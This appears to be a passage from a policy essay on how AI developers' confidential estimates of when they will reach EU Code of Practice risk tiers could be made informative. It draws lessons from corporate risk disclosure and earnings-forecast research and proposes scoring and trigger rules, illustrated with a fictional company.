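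Benchmark scores also become a weaker guide to risk tiers as models improve. Astra scored 100% on ExploitBench, which tests whether a model can turn known software flaws into working attacks, and OpenAI worried that the model had seen some of the answers in training. OpenAI built a replacement test from 20 more recent flaws and relied on experts for much of the rest of its assessment. A developer estimating when its models will reach the Critical tier therefore has much less data to extrapolate from than it had for the High tier.

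## Incentives, and what would make the estimates informative

A timing estimate is informative if it could change what the AI Office believes or does. To make it informative, a developer should name an event that outsiders can check, give probabilities for when it will happen, and draw on knowledge that outsiders lack, such as a training schedule. The developer should also revise the estimate when the evidence changes and use it to decide when to build safeguards.

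Suppose the fictional company Larkfield files an entry in January 2027 for tier 3, which covers models that can carry out 160-hour cyber attacks half the time. It could write this pro forma entry:

> We expect to reach tier 3 in the medium term, most likely between 2028 and 2033. This reflects expert judgment and current trends. We follow developments closely and will adopt appropriate safeguards in good time.

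Or it could write an informative one:

> We estimate a 15% chance of having a tier 3 model by the end of June 2027 and a 55% chance by the end of December. An outside tester will decide whether a model has reached the tier. Our best finished model has a time horizon of 40 hours. We will finish the next one in May, and a half-trained version already has a horizon of 70 hours. If the version we test in March exceeds 110 hours, we will raise the June figure to 40%. Tier 3 security takes five months to install. We will start once we estimate a 25% chance of reaching the tier within six months.

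| Test | Pro forma entry | Informative entry |
|---|---|---|
| Checkable event | Tier 3, with no agreed test | An outside tester's result |
| Probabilities | "Most likely", with no figure | 15% and 55% at fixed dates |
| Inside knowledge | None | Half-trained model's horizon; May finish |
| Response to evidence | None stated | March result could raise June figure to 40% |
| Decision about safeguards | "In good time" | Work starts at a 25% chance within six months |

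The informative entry also gives the AI Office something to object to. If Larkfield starts the security work in March, that work will end in August, three months after Larkfield finishes the model. The Office could ask Larkfield to start now. It could not find a mistake like that in the pro forma entry.

The Office can tell whether an entry contains probabilities by reading it once, but it needs at least two versions, and the test results from the time between them, to tell whether a developer responds to evidence. It is harder to check whether an estimate draws on inside knowledge, but the Office could compare the estimate with its own forecast from public data. An estimate that matches the public trend still has some value, because it suggests that the developer isn't training a model that would depart from the trend, but a developer whose estimates match the trend every year is probably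 just copying it.

### Pressures on the writer

Developers' timing estimates are confidential, so nobody outside the AI Office can measure how developers bias them. The closest evidence comes from company reporting, where managers have long had to make statements about the future that readers may hold against them.

Developers have a reason to give a late date, because an early one makes the AI Office ask why their safeguards aren't ready. Managers of listed Japanese companies face a similar temptation, because those companies are effectively compelled to forecast their earnings. *Optimistic bias in management forecasts by Japanese firms to avoid forecasting losses* (Hah, Kim and Cho, 2011) traced 61.6% of the overall optimistic bias to the 5.25% of companies that avoided forecasting a loss. Developers may behave the same way near any date that would cost them money. If the Office treated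 a crossing within six months as "soon" enough to stop work on a model, developers would have a reason to estimate seven months.

A developer that gives a late date can look negligent if the model arrives sooner, so it has a reason to give an earlier one. Nelson and Pritchard (2014), in *Carrot or Stick?*, cite research on US managers who expect bad news and warn investors early to make lawsuits less likely and less expensive. These warnings deter some kinds of lawsuit and reduce the cost of resolving others. The pressure is probably weaker for a timing estimate, since few people will ever see the date.

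An exact date can reveal product plans, so developers have a reason to be vague. Hope, Hu and Lu (2016), in *The benefits of specific risk-factor disclosures*, measured how specific the risk sections of US annual reports were by counting names, dates and amounts relative to each section's length. Companies with more to lose from informing competitors wrote less specific sections. The AI Office has to protect trade secrets, so developers have less reason to be vague with it than with the public.

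A company can attract investors by publicly predicting an early date for a dangerous capability, since this suggests that it is ahead. Todd found that company leaders' public forecasts were slightly too optimistic. Investors don't see confidential filings, so a company could predict rapid progress in interviews and file a distant date with the AI Office. The Office should compare each company's filing with its public forecasts.

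An estimate with a wide range protects the developer whatever happens. *Are Lengthy and Boilerplate Risk Factor Disclosures Inadequate?* (2018) draws on more than 500 US judicial opinions and on letters from the Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC), which regulates US stock markets. Judges were less likely to find a company's risk warnings inadequate if the warnings were longer and less specific. The SEC was less likely to object to warnings that resembled those of other companies in the same industry. Official guidance had asked for concise, specific text. But a vague warning covers more of what can go wrong, and some judges treated length as a sign of substance. One judge who ruled for Motorola noted that its risk warnings filled more than eight pages.

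AI developers may copy each other for a similar reason. The Code requires a "state-of-the-art" framework. A commenter on the blog of the AI Futures Project, the group behind *AI 2027*, passed on someone else's prediction that the AI Office will take this to mean "really good by industry standards". If so, a developer whose entry is as vague as everyone else's has little to fear from the AI Office.

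In a confidential filing, the marketing motive mostly disappears and the fear of looking negligent weakens. The other pressures push developers toward late dates and wide ranges, so the AI Office should expect both.

### What happened when companies had to disclose risks

Since 2005, the SEC has required most US public companies to describe their main risks in their annual reports. Many already did so because a 1995 law protects forecasts from lawsuits if a company publishes "meaningful cautionary statements" with them. Nelson and Pritchard compared disclosures from 1996 to 2010, before and after the requirement, at 181 companies with a high risk of being sued and 112 with a low risk.

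The 2005 rule mainly affected companies that had little fear of lawsuits. Their median risk section never exceeded 600 words while these sections were voluntary, then grew sharply under the rule. Companies at high risk of lawsuits had already been writing more each year, and their median rose from 265 words in 1996 to 6,602 in 2010.

Companies copied much of this text from the previous year. Nelson and Pritchard scored each section's similarity to the company's section from the year before, with 1 meaning identical. The median was about 0.61 for high-risk companies and 0.77 for low-risk ones, compared with 0.01 for sections by different companies. Low-risk companies rewrote their sections when the rule came in, but their scores soon returned to the old level.

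When disclosure was voluntary, the risk sections of high-risk companies were significantly more informative about future swings in their share prices than those of low-risk companies. After the rule made disclosure mandatory, the difference was no longer significant, which Nelson and Pritchard interpret as the two groups converging. They conclude that some companies won't disclose risks properly unless a regulator makes them. The same may be true of AI developers, none of which is known to have published a dated estimate voluntarily.

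The benefits of a mandate can fade. Beatty, Cheng and Zhang (2019), in *Are Risk Factor Disclosures Still Relevant?*, found that stock, option and bond markets reacted to unexpected risk disclosures from 2006 to 2008, but significantly less from 2009 to 2014. The decline came largely from new disclosures rather than repeated text, so making companies write something new each year probably would not have prevented it.

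More specific risk sections were more useful to readers. Hope and colleagues found that share prices moved more in the three days around a filing when its risk section was more specific. They also studied Morgan Stanley analysts, who give a good and a bad scenario for each share price. The gap between the scenarios was a reliable guide to risk only for companies with more specific risk sections. To check that companies with specific sections weren't unusual in some other way, they paired the 2006 text with market reactions from 2001 to 2004, before the rule, and found no effect.

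Japanese earnings forecasts resemble timing estimates more closely than US risk sections do, because they are numbers with a deadline. Kato, Skinner and Kunimura (2009), in *Management Forecasts in Japan*, found that managers started the year with forecasts that were too high, then lowered them until most companies could meet or beat them. The bias was larger at companies with a history of optimism, so concern for their reputation had not eliminated it. An AI developer could do something similar by keeping a distant date in its framework until shortly before it reaches the tier.

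### What legal protection did

The 1995 law was meant to encourage companies to make more forecasts, and after a slow start it seems to have worked. In 1997 the SEC reported no improvement, partly because courts had not yet explained how the law's protection applied, according to FindLaw's *Securities Litigation*. But *The Impact of Securities Litigation Reform on the Disclosure of Forward‐Looking Information* (Johnson, Kasznik and Nelson, 2001) studied 523 computer and pharmaceutical companies and found that significantly more of them issued forecasts after the law passed. The increase was larger at companies with a higher risk of being sued.

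Critics feared that legal protection would let companies mislead investors, using the 2005 rule on risk sections as a "license to lie" in their forecasts (HKUST, 2022). Johnson and colleagues found that companies issued more forecasts after the 1995 law, with no significant change in forecast errors. This is some reassurance, although the study predates the 2005 rule.

AI developers that sign the Code already have to make a forecast, so protection would help mainly if it made them willing to be more precise. The AI Office could promise not to penalize an honest estimate that turns out wrong, provided the developer had kept it up to date. That condition has a US precedent. Nelson and Pritchard report that one appeals court refused to protect a company whose warnings "remained fixed even as the risks changed".

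### Where the comparison fails

Investors can sell their shares if they dislike a vague report, but the AI Office can't respond to a vague estimate that way. It also can't use market reactions to tell which estimates are informative. It has to wait longer for results, because companies report earnings every year, while a developer may take several years to reach a tier. The developer also defines its own tiers, whereas companies report earnings under accounting rules that others wrote.

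Profits are also easier to predict than capabilities. Managers know their orders and costs but still make biased forecasts. A developer may not know what its next training run will produce, so the Office will find it harder to distinguish bias from bad luck.

The AI Office will probably have no more than 60 estimates to read, while the SEC supervises thousands of companies. The Office can also ask the people who wrote the estimates to explain them. Close reading could prevent much of the copying that made US risk sections less useful, but only if the Office has someone to do it.

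### Whether a poor estimate is worth having

Nobody appears to have published a full argument for or against the timing requirement itself, but people writing about the Code, company disclosure and forecasting have made most of the arguments that apply to it.

The best reason to require even poor estimates is that they force developers to plan. METR writes that the estimates in its template are meant to help developers "deploy appropriate mitigations in time". Before developing a model at the cyber tier, a developer following the template must have security that would stop most malicious attackers. It can't follow that rule without some idea of when it will have such a model.

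In *How the EU's Code of Practice Advances AI Safety* (AI Frontiers, 2025), Henry Papadatos welcomes the Code's tiers because companies have to decide in advance which capabilities would be unacceptable, rather than use their discretion around the time of release. An expected date for reaching a tier gives that decision a deadline. Papadatos also considers it a crucial gap that the Code leaves out models developers use only internally. The timing estimate narrows this gap a little, because it covers every model a developer has.

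An estimate also leaves a record that the AI Office can later compare with what happened. Hope and colleagues cite an older complaint that risk disclosures are hard to judge because nobody makes this comparison, and reply that specific disclosures are easier to verify. Verification is easier still if a developer states its assumptions, because the AI Office can then see whether it was wrong about its computing power, its methods or how hard the tier was to reach.

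The main argument that the requirement is just paperwork is that enforcement is weak. Papadatos warns that companies keep discretion over how they categorize risk, that the Code's success depends on the Commission's political will and resources, and that some developers may treat fines as a cost of doing business. The people who drafted the safety chapter had a similar worry. In a statement published with the European Commission's final text in July 2025, they wrote that it was "nobody's job" at the AI Office to follow the frontier of AI development and work out what it meant for the Office. They recommended a foresight unit staffed by people with a strong technical record. Without such staff, even an excellent estimate would go unused. The Office could fix this easily, since a few people could read 60 entries in a few weeks.

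A more serious objection is that the forecasts could give false assurance. A pro forma entry wastes a few hours, but a confident date of 2031 could persuade the Office to put off hiring specialists it needs in 2027. Biology experts predicted that AI would match top virologists more than five years later than it did, and *Where Would Good Forecasts Most Help AI Governance Efforts?* doubts that the skill of superforecasters carries over to the AI questions that matter most for policy. But the Office has to assume some timing when it hires, and its own guess could easily be worse. It can limit the danger by planning around the date by which a developer sees a 10% chance of reaching the tier, and by disregarding distant dates given without reasons.

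### Scoring past estimates

The AI Office could grade past estimates with the Brier score, on which lower is better. Suppose Larkfield reaches tier 3 by the date in its estimate. An estimate of 10% would score (1 − 0.1)², or 0.81, and an estimate of 70% would score (1 − 0.7)², or 0.09. If Larkfield doesn't reach the tier by then, the 10% estimate would score 0.01 and the 70% estimate would score 0.49.

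The score rewards honesty. If Larkfield believes the probability is p but files q, it should expect a score of:

p(1 − q)² + (1 − p)q²

The expected score is lowest when the probability a developer files, q, equals the probability it believes, p. If Larkfield believes 70% and files 70%, its expected score is 0.21. If it files 10% to avoid awkward questions, its expected score is 0.57. Scoring encourages honest estimates only if Larkfield cares more about its score than about avoiding the questions, so the Office would have to give the score some consequence, such as closer scrutiny of developers with bad records.

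One outcome is weak evidence of a forecaster's skill. Events with a 10% chance should happen one time in ten, so even a forecaster with perfect judgment will sometimes score 0.81. If a forecaster gives 10% to ten such events and one happens, the average score is 0.09. Someone who gave 70% to all ten would average 0.45, which is worse, despite scoring far better on the one event that happened. A single crossing is some evidence that 10% was too low, but it doesn't show whether a developer that gave a higher number had insight or always gives high numbers.

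Few developers will cross a tier in any year, so the Office would need more outcomes to score. It could ask for forecasts of milestones, as the second draft of the Code would have done. Larkfield might give the probabilities that its best model will have a horizon above 80, above 120 and above 160 hours by June. One unusually good model could pass all three marks, so these forecasts would be less informative than three independent ones. They would still show within months whether Larkfield tends to expect progress too late.

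The Office should also weight each estimate's score by how long the estimate stood. Suppose Larkfield starts 2027 with a 10% estimate of reaching tier 3 by the end of the year, raises it to 95% on December 1, and reaches the tier that month. Its last estimate scores almost zero, but its average score over the year is 0.74. Averaging would discourage the late revisions that Kato and colleagues found in Japan.

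Scoring forecasts could also discourage caution. A developer that forecast a 70% chance of reaching a higher tier, then delayed the training run for safety reasons, would get a worse score. The Office could avoid this by asking for forecasts that assume the run goes ahead as planned, and not scoring them if it doesn't.

### Changing the rules

Common tier definitions would make estimates comparable and prevent a developer from choosing a convenient next tier. Papadatos thinks standard thresholds set by regulators would be more consistent but are hard to define for every risk today. Developers also worry about different risks. METR notes that NVIDIA's and Cohere's policies emphasize risks in particular fields of use, not only catastrophes. A realistic start would be for every developer to forecast the same cyber attack event and the same AI research event, while keeping its own tiers for deciding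 on safeguards.

Outside review could reduce bias, though the evidence is indirect. Nagata and Nguyen (2017) cite a finding by Kato and colleagues that Japanese companies with more institutional shareholders, such as pension funds, make less biased forecasts. Scrutiny by these investors may reduce the bias, or they may prefer companies that are already honest. AI Lab Watch's *What AI companies should do* proposes that developers eventually show their risk assessments and deployment plans to outside auditors, who would publish summaries with an overall risk estimate. The same auditors could review the timing estimate. Outsiders already compare published frameworks with the Code, as in the Future of Life Institute's *Indicator Risk Analysis and Evaluation* (2025), but only someone with confidential access could check whether a date matches the training schedule.

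Shorter update intervals would help, because if AI time horizons double every 4.3 months, they grow about sevenfold between annual reviews. But with a quarterly deadline, developers could easily submit the same paragraph four times a year. It would be better to require an update after each major training run and after any large change in the estimated probability of reaching a higher tier in the coming year. In each update, the developer should have to explain what it has learned since the last one.

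Triggers that start safeguards when an estimate passes a set probability would do the most to make the estimate matter. A company can set its trigger by comparing costs. If being unprepared would cost Larkfield ten times as much as starting its safeguards six months early, it should start once the chance of reaching the tier in that period exceeds 10%. Much of the harm from an attack would fall on the public, so a trigger that Larkfield chose for its own benefit would probably be too high, and the AI Office should question it.

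A trigger also gives the developer a new reason to lower its estimate. If Larkfield has to spend money at 25%, its managers may prefer an estimate of 20%. Larkfield could guard against this by starting work at a 25% chance or at a measured horizon of 80 hours, whichever comes first. Its managers could still lower the forecast, but the work would start anyway once an outside tester measured 80 hours. The forecast would remain useful when Larkfield plans an unusually large training run that could take it from below 80 hours to tier 3 in one step.
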